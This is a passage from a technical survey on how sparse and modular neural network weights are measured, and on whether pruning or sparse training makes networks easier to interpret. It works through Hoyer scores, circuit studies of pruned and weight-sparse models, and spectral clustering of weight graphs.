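The measures give different results for the Laplace weights. Their kurtosis is twice that of the Gaussian weights, which suggests that they are sparse, but none of them is zero, so they are completely dense by the share of zeros. The Hoyer measure puts them much closer to the Gaussian weights than to the line detector. This seems the fairest assessment, because the largest tenth of the Laplace weights carries only about a third of the total magnitude, compared with about a quarter for the Gaussian weights.

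When weights have much fatter tails, a few values are far larger than all the rest, and keeping only those loses little, according to *Implicit Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks Trained with Heavy-Tailed SGD* (2023). *Heavy Tails in SGD and Compressibility of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that large sets of random weights with such tails are easier to compress this way the fatter their tails are. Blazek and Lin's claim is about fat-tailed weights, not zeros, so it needs a measure of concentration and a statement of how fat the tails are.

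### Sparse weights and sparse activity

A network can also have sparse activity, meaning that few of its units respond to any one input. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of some 300 papers, calls this ephemeral sparsity because the pattern of zeros changes with each example, whereas the zeros among the weights stay the same. The same formulas apply to both activity and weights.

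Sparse weights don't guarantee sparse activations, or vice versa. A neuron with a single non-zero weight, on a pixel near the centre that is bright in most digits, has very sparse weights but responds to most images. A neuron with 784 sizeable weights can respond to almost no images if its bias is low enough. Even without training, about half the units in a ReLU layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases output zero for any given image.

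Hoyer's experiments show how much readable features depend on whether weights or activity are made sparse. His method describes each image as a sum of basis images, each multiplied by a coefficient. The basis images play a role similar to weights, and the coefficients a role similar to activity. On a set of face photographs, he got local parts of faces when he fixed the sparseness of the basis images at 0.8, but whole faces when he fixed the coefficients at 0.8 and left the basis images free. On small patches of natural scenes, though, sparse coefficients gave edges and lines where the standard method had given round blobs.

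In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) imposed both kinds of sparsity on language models. They trained models in which as few as one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, and limited activity to about one value in four at many points in the network. They found that making the weights sparser also made the activity in the network's main channels sparser, which they measured with kurtosis because those values are rarely exactly zero.

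### Zeros that the designer put there

Hoefler and colleagues call the built-in zeros of a convolutional layer "designed sparsity". If those zeros are included in the calculation, the result mostly reflects the architecture rather than what the network has learned. For example, a 5×5 filter with 25 equal weights, which blurs the image, has a Hoyer score of 0, the lowest possible. Written as one row of the full matrix, with those 25 weights and 759 zeros, it scores 0.85.

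A sparsity score used to study learning should therefore cover only the weights that training could change. By that rule the blur filter is dense, and a convolutional network does not count as sparse just because it is convolutional. The full matrix is still the right thing to score when measuring how many connections a reader would have to follow.

### Sparse is not the same as localised

Hurley and Rickard assume that the order of the values does not affect sparsity. In an image, however, the order determines where each value appears. Shuffling the 784 pixels of the line detector leaves its number of zeros, Hoyer score, Gini index, IPR and kurtosis unchanged, but turns the picture from a red stripe between two blue ones into fifteen scattered dots.

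Weights are localised if the large ones lie close together in the image, so measuring localisation requires their positions. One way is to find the centre of the squared weights and calculate their typical (root-mean-square) distance from it. For the line detector this distance is 1.5 pixels, and shuffling the weights would increase it to about 11. Ingrosso and Goldt used the IPR to track how localised neurons became during training. This worked because their other neurons had wavy patterns spread over the whole image, but the IPR is the same for a compact patch as for the same weights scattered across the image.

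*Seeing is Believing* gives every neuron a position in space and adds a penalty to the training loss for each connection, equal to the size of the weight times the length of the connection. The penalty encourages only sparsity if every connection is treated as equally long. If it instead uses the distance between the neurons, it also encourages them to connect to their neighbours.

### How training produces sparse weights

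With equal lengths, that cost is L1 regularisation, the standard penalty for sparse weights. It adds the sum of the magnitudes to the loss:

new loss = loss + λ Σ|w|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights would be more direct, but it has no useful gradient, because a small change to a non-zero weight leaves the number as it was.

The L1 penalty produces zeros because it pulls every weight towards zero with the same force λ, however small the weight is. Suppose that without a penalty the weights would settle at (3, 1, 0.1, 0.1), and that moving a weight a distance d from its value there adds ½d² to the loss. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.2, the weights settle at (2.8, 0.8, 0, 0), and the Hoyer score rises from 0.67 to 0.76. L2 regularisation, or weight decay, uses a penalty of ½λΣw², and its pull weakens as a weight shrinks. With the same λ, it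 would divide every weight by 1.2 and leave all the concentration scores unchanged.

In a real network, gradient descent takes steps of finite size and tends to hop back and forth across zero, leaving many weights tiny instead of zero. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2022) report that earlier attempts to compress networks with L1 had failed. They instead write each weight as a product of two numbers and apply weight decay to both, which they prove is equivalent to an L1 penalty. L1 also shrinks the large weights that the network needs, such as the 3 in the example. *DeepHoyer* (2019) therefore uses a penalty based on the Hoyer measure, which does not decrease when all the weights shrink by the same factor.

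The other usual method is magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. Hoefler and colleagues say it does surprisingly well for such a simple method, but they give a small example where it picks the wrong weight. The loss is 2x² + 0.5y², and training has stopped at x = 0.1 and y = −0.3. Magnitude pruning removes x, the smaller weight, which leaves a loss of 0.045, while removing y would leave 0.02.

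A pruned network's sparsity score also depends on whether the measure includes the removed weights. Pruning (3, 1, 0.1, 0.1) to (3, 1, 0, 0) raises the Gini index from 0.57 to 0.63, but the two remaining weights alone have an index of only 0.25. Diao and colleagues measured only the remaining weights over repeated rounds of pruning. They found that sparsity first fell, then rose as the network began to lose accuracy, and fell again as the network collapsed.

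### Why a sparsity figure needs a baseline

A Hoyer score of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing that random Gaussian weights score 0.21. The natural baseline for a trained layer is the same layer before training, scored in the same way. For a claim that one training method gives sparser weights than another, the baseline is a network of the same architecture and similar accuracy trained by the other method. Accuracy must be similar because setting nearly every weight to zero gives a very sparse but useless network.

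Published figures are often hard to compare. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, reviewed 81 papers and found so few shared benchmarks and metrics that they could hardly tell how much progress the field had made in thirty years. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) still found unclear comparisons, as well as badly chosen training settings in several papers.

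The share of zeros can understate how sparse a network is. If pruning removes all of a neuron's outgoing weights, its incoming weights have no effect even though they are not zero. In *Connectivity Matters*, Vysogorets and Kempe (2021) give the example of a network with 21 connections. Pruning removes 11 of them (52%) and cuts off another five, so 76% no longer have any effect. When they randomly pruned 99% of the weights in a fully connected digit network, only about one weight in 1,000 still had any effect, although one in 100 had not been pruned.

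Their paper also shows why random pruning is a useful baseline. When networks were pruned before training, removing weights at random worked as well as or better than more sophisticated methods, provided each layer lost a suitable share of its weights. At moderate levels of pruning, researchers could shuffle the surviving connections within each layer before training without hurting accuracy, so one can learn very little about the task from the positions of the zeros in such a network.

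## Whether sparse networks are easier to understand

Researchers can make almost any network sparse. The usual reason to expect sparsity to make a network easier to understand is that explaining a unit means accounting for every input that affects it. If all but four of a unit's 784 incoming weights are zero, only four inputs affect it, so a network whose weights are mostly zero has far fewer interactions to explain.

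A stronger version of the argument is that sparsity also changes what the units learn. In the sparse language models of Gao and colleagues, each neuron has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an online post about the same work, adds that sparse weights prevent interference weights. These are by-products of features overlapping in superposition, and someone studying a dense network could waste a lot of time trying to explain them.

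Sparsity could also make a network harder to understand, because a network with few weights left might have to use each unit for several functions. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered both possibilities and a third, that pruning makes no difference until the network starts to lose accuracy. Their results supported the third.

### Pruning convolutional networks

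Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of its remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. It stayed as accurate as the original through eight rounds, which left 16.8% of the weights (0.8⁸). They then scored 2,048 of its later channels with network dissection, which counts a channel as interpretable if it is active in roughly the image regions that people have labelled with some concept.

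Pruning barely changed the number of interpretable channels until only 16.8% of the weights remained, after which the number fell along with accuracy. Pruning did not clearly raise the number in any of three networks that started from different random weights. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable channels were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept.

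The channels did not become more readable, which is evidence against the stronger version of the argument. It is weak evidence about the simpler version, because network dissection measures only what a channel responds to. The connections between channels might still have become easier to follow.

In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) pruned two ResNets and two vision transformers in similar steps and looked at their attribution maps, which are heat maps of pixel scores. One measure is the fraction of a map's total score that falls on the object. If the object is a dog and its pixels get 60 of the map's 100 points, the fraction is 0.6.

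ResNet18 had a "sweet spot", where accuracy and map scores both improved, at 15% sparsity, and ResNet50 had one at 25.8%. One transformer had a partial sweet spot at 50% and the other had none. With four networks, several kinds of map and many levels of sparsity, a few such peaks could easily occur by chance. Removing a quarter of a network's weights also hardly makes it smaller for a person trying to understand it.

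Cassano and colleagues conclude that pruning generally makes the maps worse, although in the ResNets the scores held steady or rose even as accuracy fell. It seems unlikely that the explanations improved as the networks became less accurate. More likely, the measure gives higher scores to maps that highlight the object, whether or not the network relied on it. If a network recognises dogs by the grass behind them, a correct map would highlight the grass and get a low score.

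Cassano and colleagues summarise earlier studies of convolutional networks, whose results are just as mixed. One study found no significant relationship between pruning and interpretability in GoogLeNet. Another found that light pruning made a VGG network easier to interpret, while heavy pruning made it harder. In a third, heat maps shifted from the object to the background as pruning continued.

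### Five levels of a vision transformer

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested pruning more thoroughly, though on a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its layers alternate between attention, which moves information between patches, and small fully connected networks (MLPs), which process each patch separately. Zhang's main model, DeiT-III, correctly labels 83.7% of ImageNet's validation images.

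The main pruning method, Wanda, ranks each weight by its size times the typical activity of its input. Unlike magnitude pruning, it doesn't keep a large weight whose input is always zero. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, then trained the network for two more passes through the images to recover accuracy. The final accuracy was 80.4% with 70% of the weights removed and 61.5% with 90% removed.

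Those two passes would change even an unpruned network, so as a control, Zhang gave an unpruned copy the same extra training. The table compares the four networks at five levels, from the weights to the input.

| Level | Measure | Simpler or better if | Original | Finetuned control | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Modularity gap | higher | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
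| Neurons | How well a neuron separates one class from the rest | higher | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Autoencoder features | The same, for learned features | higher | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Class circuits | Size, % of nodes | lower | 15.0 | – | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Attribution maps | Lead over a random pixel order | higher | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The modularity gap measures how much more cleanly a network's weight graph splits into groups than shuffled copies of it do. The gap doubled at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90%. Most of the increase came from the positions of the zero weights. When Zhang kept the zeros in place and shuffled only the remaining weights, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

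Extra training alone lowered the neuron score from 0.853 to 0.773, on a scale from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect separation). The 70% pruned network scored 0.791, so pruning recovered a little of the loss. Without the control, pruning would seem to have made the neurons worse. Cassano and colleagues' sweet spots should be read with the same caution, because their pruned networks had also gone through additional rounds of training.

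Features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few learned features, became slightly less specific to one class. To test attribution maps, Zhang deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them and measured how fast the network lost confidence. A faster drop normally means a better map. Pruned networks lost confidence faster, but they also did so when pixels were deleted in random order, and at 90% sparsity the maps did barely better than random. Pruning had made the networks fragile. When Zhang froze a random 10% of the nodes at their average values, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned networks kept about half, and the 90% pruned networks kept almost none.

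### Comparing circuits at equal fidelity

Class circuits are the most direct test of whether the network's decisions became simpler. The circuit for a class such as the American alligator is a small set of nodes that still reproduces the network's decision on whether an image shows an alligator when every other node is fixed at its average value. A node here is one of 74,160 activations, such as the output of a single hidden neuron or one attention component. Zhang found the circuits by training an on-off switch for every node, with a penalty on the number of switches left on.

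A small circuit is no achievement if it reproduces the network badly, so Zhang compared circuits only at equal fidelity. The measure is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

A circuit that agrees with its network on 90% of images gets κ = 0.8 if chance agreement is 50%, but only 0.5 if chance agreement is 80%. Correcting for chance matters because the 90% pruned networks rarely predict some classes, and a circuit can agree with such a network on most images by never predicting the class. For each class, Zhang trimmed the circuits until they were no more faithful than the least faithful one. The original network's alligator circuit had κ = 0.72 and the least faithful alligator circuit had 0.68, so Zhang trimmed the original network's circuit from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes.

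Averaged over 100 classes, circuits took up 15.0% of the nodes in the original network and 15.8% after 70% pruning. Only 31 classes had a smaller circuit after pruning. In a separate comparison, extra training alone added 0.24 percentage points to the average circuit size, and pruning added another 0.58. These differences are small, but they are the opposite of what one would hope for from pruning. Pruning also didn't make the circuits of different classes more separate. Nodes that belong to at least 90% of the circuits made up 17.7% of the average circuit in the original network and 18.4% after 70% pruning.

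The circuits seem to contain what the network needs to recognize each class. Zhang pruned the network to 70% in one step, without retraining, and then restored only the removed weights that lay inside a class's original circuit. Across the 100 classes, this reversed 93% of the drop in the log probability of the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere reversed at most 42%. Pruning reduced accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the circuit brought it back to 92%.

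However, the size comparison depends on how normalisation is handled. A transformer's normalisation steps (LayerNorm) rescale activations to a standard size. Freezing most of the nodes makes the activations smaller, but the normalisation scales them up again, so a few nodes can replace many. Zhang prevented this by capping the amplification at its level in the full network. Without the cap, the pruned circuits were slightly smaller than the dense ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. None of the settings Zhang tried clearly reduced circuit size.

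### Counting weights instead of nodes

The same pruned circuits look simpler when measured by the number of weights. At 70% sparsity they contain about a third as many weights as the original circuits, and at 90% they contain about a ninth as many.

Suppose the original network has 1,000 weights. Its average circuit contains 22.8% of them, or 228. Pruning to 70% sparsity leaves 300 weights, and the average circuit contains 24.2% of those, or about 73. That is 3.1 times fewer, even though the circuit's share of the remaining weights is slightly larger. At 90% sparsity, the circuit contains 24.9% of 100 weights, or about 25, which is 9.2 times fewer than in the original network. Because pruning removes weights throughout the network, almost any set of nodes, even one picked at random, would show a similar drop.

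A network with fewer weights is somewhat easier to read because it has fewer connections to trace. But every node still needs a description, which is why Zhang counts nodes. By that count, the circuits in both networks are too large for a person to read, at about 11,100 nodes in one (15.0% of 74,160) and 11,700 in the other (15.8%).

### Training with sparse weights from the start

Gao and colleagues used the weight-sparse training described earlier, which keeps only the largest weights in each matrix. They steadily reduced the number of weights kept over the first half of training. Gradients still reach the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if it is useful. The networks can also be much wider than dense ones with the same number of non-zero weights, so more concepts can have their own unit.

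Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 small Python code tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct answer. They froze all nodes outside the circuit at their average values, as Zhang later did, and then counted the circuit's edges, meaning its non-zero weights.

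The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's when the two models had equal pretraining loss, meaning they were about equally good at predicting code in general. Removing only the circuit's nodes from the sparse model badly damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Some circuits are small enough to read in full, such as the one for quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that copies information from earlier words to later ones, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's four main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 that the circuit uses.

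A second circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. If this description is right, a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to omit the second bracket. Gao and colleagues tested this on the whole model, not just the circuit, and the model made the predicted mistake. This correct prediction about new inputs is much better evidence for the description than a diagram of the circuit. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

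Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. At a given width, sparser models are also worse at predicting code. Working out each circuit by hand took about a day, and in harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

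### Drori's objection

A small, readable circuit may still be a wrong account of the network. Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) repeated the work with small two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two of three language tasks, all three sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third task, only two did, and by a smaller margin. Because Drori counted nodes, it is somewhat less likely that the advantage of sparse training is just the counting effect in Zhang's pruned networks.

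Drori then checked whether the circuits did what the full models do, and found that they often did not. One test began with a task in which the model had to predict the pronoun at the end of text such as "when leo ran to the beach, he". Drori replaced this with a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A language model would have no reason to learn this rule, but the search still found a circuit that followed it with more than 95% accuracy. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

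Individual nodes also changed roles. One that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names in the circuit. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attends back to the name attended evenly to the whole sentence, so the circuit left out a central part of how the model works.

The most worrying result is that circuits can do well on the sentences used to find them but fail on new ones. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun should match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed with the wrong rule, "choose the gender that the second name does not have". The full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it cannot have been relying on the wrong rule. Out of 100 searches, 77 found a circuit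 that did well enough on the original sentences, but many of these circuits got almost all the same-gender sentences wrong.

Suppose, for example, that one node adds 3 to the score of an answer and another subtracts 3, so together they have no effect. If the search deletes only the second node, the first seems to produce the answer, although the full network never used it that way. Normalisation makes this worse by amplifying whatever is left. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger, and their behaviour on new sentences improved only sometimes.

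Drori says that these results show a flaw in the method for finding circuits and have little bearing on sparse training itself. The results may also overstate the flaw in the original work, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but thinks in hindsight that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have required around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. One commenter on Drori's post was surprised that zeroing gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite, but called the evidence about changed roles "very crisp". Another reported similar problems with a different method and proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to delete. In the toy example, the adversary would leave the second node in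 place and the false explanation would fail.

Gao and colleagues accept that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Their bracket experiment is stronger evidence than the circuit sizes because it tested a prediction about the whole model. The single-weight tests of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also favoured sparse training, and they do not depend on finding circuits. The case for sparse training is therefore reasonably good, but the 16-fold figure is not a good measure of how much easier the models are to understand.

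### Why training might succeed where pruning fails

Zhang suggests that the difference arises because training with sparse weights can organise a network's computation around the few connections available, whereas pruning removes connections from a computation the network learned when it had many more. Neither of Zhang's pruning methods takes into account which class a weight serves, so there is no reason to expect either to leave the classes with separate circuits.

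This is plausible, but nobody has tested it. The experiments by Zhang and by Gao and colleagues differ in too many other ways to settle it. Zhang's network had to tell an object in an image from 999 alternatives, while Gao and colleagues' models had to choose between two symbols in Python code. Zhang removed at most 90% of the weights, whereas about 99.9% of the weights were zero in the sparsest language models. A fair test would train Zhang's vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch and compare its circuits with those of a pruned copy at the same sparsity and accuracy.

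Frankle and Bau's experiment gives some reason to doubt that sparse networks are easier to understand. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained, so the network could reorganise around the remaining connections. Its channels did not become more readable. However, they measured channels, not circuits, and they chose which weights to remove from a network that had trained with more connections.

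Another complication is that simpler circuits may already exist in densely trained networks, hidden by the choice of units. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a trained weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This creates new units between A and B, each connected to only a few inputs and a few outputs. In language models with up to 27 billion parameters, circuits made of these units generally needed fewer connections than circuits from rival methods that were equally faithful to the original model. The method doesn't require training a sparse model from scratch. The rotated network described earlier is a small example of dense weights hiding a very simple arrangement. Zhang points out that this method makes new units, whereas pruning keeps the original ones. Pruning may fail partly because the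 original units are the wrong ones to interpret.

The failures of pruning matter less for Blazek and Lin's claim than they might seem to, because essence neural networks do not get their sparsity from pruning a trained network. But their claim still shares the weakness of the general argument, because a few dominant weights are easy to explain only if the units they connect are also easy to explain.

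### From transformers to convolutional networks

Frankle and Bau studied convolutional networks, as did Cassano and colleagues in half of their study. The circuit results of Zhang, Gao and colleagues, Drori, and Yan and colleagues all come from transformers, but some of the lessons should carry over to convolutional networks. Any pruned network has fewer weights in its circuits whether or not its decisions are simpler, and extra training can change any network's scores. Drori also mentions earlier work in which a similar search for useful parts did well on vision tasks in networks with random weights, so searches in vision networks could also find circuits that were never really there.

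The problem with normalisation may be milder in many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, because they use batch normalisation. After training, batch normalisation divides by fixed numbers, so deleting some channels does not automatically amplify the rest.

Because of weight sharing, removing one weight from the 5×5 filter in the first section removes 576 connections, one for each position where the filter fits into a 28×28 image. But a 5×5 first-layer filter on a greyscale image has only 25 weights, few enough to understand without pruning. Filters in deeper layers are harder to understand, and pruning may not help much there. For example, a filter with a 3×3 grid for each of 64 incoming channels has 576 weights. If pruning removes 90% of them at random, about 58 remain. A channel is cut off only if all nine of its weights are removed, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39%. About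 39 of the 64 channels therefore still feed the filter, so a reader has to understand more than half of its original inputs even though only a tenth of its weights remain.

Real pruning is not random and might do better than this. Training could also favour filters that take input from only a few channels. The closest evidence Zhang cites comes from convolutional networks trained to divide their weights into well-separated groups, which ended up with smaller class circuits. But that training rewarded modularity, not sparsity alone.

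## Modularity of the weight graph

Blazek and Lin's third word for their weights, "modular", combines two properties. A network has structural modularity if its units form groups with strong weights inside them and weak weights between them. It has functional modularity if the groups do different things. A network with both properties would be much easier to understand, because a reader could study one group at a time and mostly ignore the others. Structural modularity is easier to measure, since it requires only the weights.

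### Turning a network into a graph

The best-known method comes from the 2021 paper *Clusterability in Neural Networks* by Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper and colleagues, and the paper it replaced, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). The method treats the network as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. In a fully connected network, every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. An edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them.

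In a convolutional network, the nodes of the graph are channels. A small grid of weights connects each channel to each channel of the next layer. The strength of that edge is the L1 norm of the grid, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. For example, a 3×3 grid with 1 in the centre and −0.125 in the other eight positions gives an edge of strength 2.

The graph omits the signs of weights, so the grid above, which picks out bright spots, has the same edge as a blurring grid with +0.125 around the centre. It also omits biases, so the line detector from earlier would still count as a well-connected member of its group, even though its bias kept it inactive on every image.

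### The normalised cut

The normalised cut, or n-cut, scores a division of the graph into groups X₁ to Xₖ:

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the edges that leave group i. The degree of a node is the total strength of its edges, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of the degrees in the group. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. Dividing by the volume stops the method from splitting off one weakly connected neuron, because all of that neuron's edges would leave its group and its term would be 1, the maximum.

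Each term is also a probability. Pick a node in the group, favouring nodes with a high degree, and follow one of its edges, favouring strong ones. The term is the chance that this step leaves the group. With k groups, the n-cut divided by k is therefore the average chance of leaving. (The standard definition is half as large, so published values are not always comparable.)

Suppose two inputs, a and b, connect to two outputs, c and d. The weights ac and bd are 4, and the weights ad and bc are 1, so every node has degree 5. If the groups are {a, c} and {b, d}, two edges of weight 1 run between them, and each group has a volume of 10. The n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4, where each term is the 20% probability that a random step from that group leaves it.

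### Spectral clustering

A person can try every division of four nodes, but no computer could do the same for the 1,818 neurons in the 2020 paper's digit networks. Spectral clustering finds a good division, though not always the best one.

It starts from the table A of edge strengths and the table D, which has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. From these it computes the normalised Laplacian:

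L = I − D⁻¹A

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, the row of L for node a is (1, 0, −0.8, −0.2), with the columns in the order a, b, c, d.

The next step is to find the eigenvectors of L. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per node, and multiplying it by L only scales it by a constant, its eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected nodes tend to have similar numbers. The four eigenvalues in the example are 0, 0.4, 1.6 and 2. The eigenvector for 0 has the same number for every node, so it doesn't distinguish any groups. The eigenvector for 0.4 has +1 for a and c and −1 for b and d.

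To find k groups, the method keeps the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which gives each node a list of k numbers. It treats each list as a point and uses the standard k-means algorithm to group nearby points. In the example, this puts a with c and b with d. The n-cut of 0.4 equals the sum of the two smallest eigenvalues, 0 and 0.4. That sum is a lower limit for any division into two groups, so no other division can have a lower n-cut.

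### Shuffled controls

We can test whether an n-cut of 0.4 is unusually low by comparing it with random arrangements of the same four weights. There are six ways to place two 4s and two 1s on the four edges. In two of them, the 4s share no node, and the best n-cut is 0.4. In the other four, both 4s meet at one node, and the best n-cut is 1.10. The example's n-cut is well below the average of 0.87, but a third of the placements reach 0.4, so the result is not statistically significant.

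Larger networks have too many arrangements to list, so researchers sample them by randomly shuffling the weights within each layer. They then cluster each shuffled copy and record its n-cut. The 2020 paper used 320 shuffled copies of each network and called a network significantly clusterable if its n-cut was lower than that of every copy.

Absolute clusterability is a network's n-cut, and relative clusterability compares that n-cut with those of shuffled copies. The four-node network is clusterable in absolute but not relative terms. A large network can be clusterable only in relative terms, because with so many weights even a small difference from the shuffled copies is unlikely to be due to chance. The modularity gap in Zhang's pruned vision transformers is a relative measure. To support Blazek and Lin's use of "modular", one would want both measures for an essence neural network and for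 a gradient-trained network of the same shape.

### Fully connected networks

The networks in the 2020 paper had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and pruning removed 90% of their weights. The researchers trained ten networks for each row of the table below and divided each network's neurons into four groups. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Dropout is a training method that randomly sets some activations to zero so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one neuron.

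| Training data | Dropout | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, in grey | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, in grey | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |
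| Random images, not learned | no | 2.09 | 2.08 | 0 of 10 |
| Random images, memorised | no | 1.88 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |

Most of the networks trained on real images were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but the groups are far from separate. With four groups, an n-cut of 2.00 means a random step leaves its group half the time, and even in the best row it does so 43% of the time. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the networks as "still rather monolithic" in absolute terms.

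Sparsity explains much of the improvement over untrained networks, whose n-cuts lay between 2.3 and 2.45. For MNIST without dropout, the pruned networks averaged 2.00, and their shuffled copies averaged 2.04. The arrangement of the nonzero weights also matters. When the researchers shuffled only those weights and kept the zeros in place, the trained networks they plotted still had lower n-cuts than the copies.

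Dropout made the groups clearer on all three image sets. This was surprising because dropout should encourage neurons to spread their weights over many inputs, which one would expect to blur the groups. Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies. Those networks also labelled only about 42% of new images correctly, so they may not be representative of networks that have learned their task well.

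The last two rows are for networks trained on images of random pixels with random labels, to test whether training always produces groups. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images and longer training, they memorised the labels and became as clusterable as the networks trained on clothing. Gradient descent therefore doesn't produce clusters automatically, and the network seems to have to learn something first. But what it learns need not make sense to a person, since random pixels contain no strokes, sleeves or other parts for the groups to represent. A low n-cut is thus weak evidence that a person could make sense of the groups.

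### Convolutional networks

When Filan and colleagues applied the same method to small convolutional networks, pruning did not produce relative clusterability as it often had in fully connected ones. Large convolutional networks trained on ImageNet were relatively clusterable, with lower n-cuts than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. The paper also covers VGG, a deeper convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. Filan and colleagues conclude that trained networks are typically more clusterable than untrained ones and often more clusterable than shuffled ones.

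These results don't support the idea that convolution makes weights modular. The small convolutional networks were not relatively clusterable, even though fully connected networks can be. The ImageNet networks were also much larger and trained on a much harder task, either of which could explain their better result. A fair test would train both architectures on the same images to similar accuracy and compare each network with its own shuffled copies.

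Convolution also gives little reason to expect groups of channels. A filter covers only nearby pixels at each position, but an ordinary convolutional layer connects every input channel to every output channel, so before training its channel graph is fully connected, like that of an MLP.

If the nodes are single values at single positions, the graph can have a low n-cut even when the layer has learned nothing. For example, the layer from the first section applies a 5×5 filter to a 28×28 image. If all 25 weights have the same value, the filter only blurs the image. But when the pixels and the outputs are divided into a left half and a right half, only 5% of the connections cross the middle, and the n-cut is 0.1, much lower than in the four-node example. The low n-cut comes from locality, which the designer built in, like the zeros of the full matrix. The boundary is also arbitrary, because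 moving it a few pixels to the left would barely change the score. Using channels as nodes removes this built-in advantage, so their graph is a better guide to what training did.

### Training for separate groups

If ordinary training doesn't separate the groups well, researchers can encourage the separation. One of two methods Filan and colleagues tried adds the smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian to the loss. If the k smallest eigenvalues were all zero, the graph would split into at least k parts with no edges between them, so lowering these eigenvalues weakens the edges between groups. In the four-node example, shrinking the two weights of 1 to 0.5 lowers the second eigenvalue from 0.4 to 0.22. Gradient descent can lower the eigenvalues gradually, without anyone choosing the groups in advance.

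The other method changes only the initial weights. Before training, it assigns neurons to groups and makes the weights within groups larger than those between them. Both methods made MLPs more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, used a simpler score, which adds up the squares of the weights:

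C = squared weights inside groups / all squared weights

In the four-node example, C is 32/34, or 0.94. With two equal groups, random weights score about 0.5. A network trained normally on CIFAR-10 scored only about 0.6, even with groups chosen by spectral clustering. Golechha and colleagues call such groups "highly enmeshed", which agrees with the high n-cuts in the 2020 paper.

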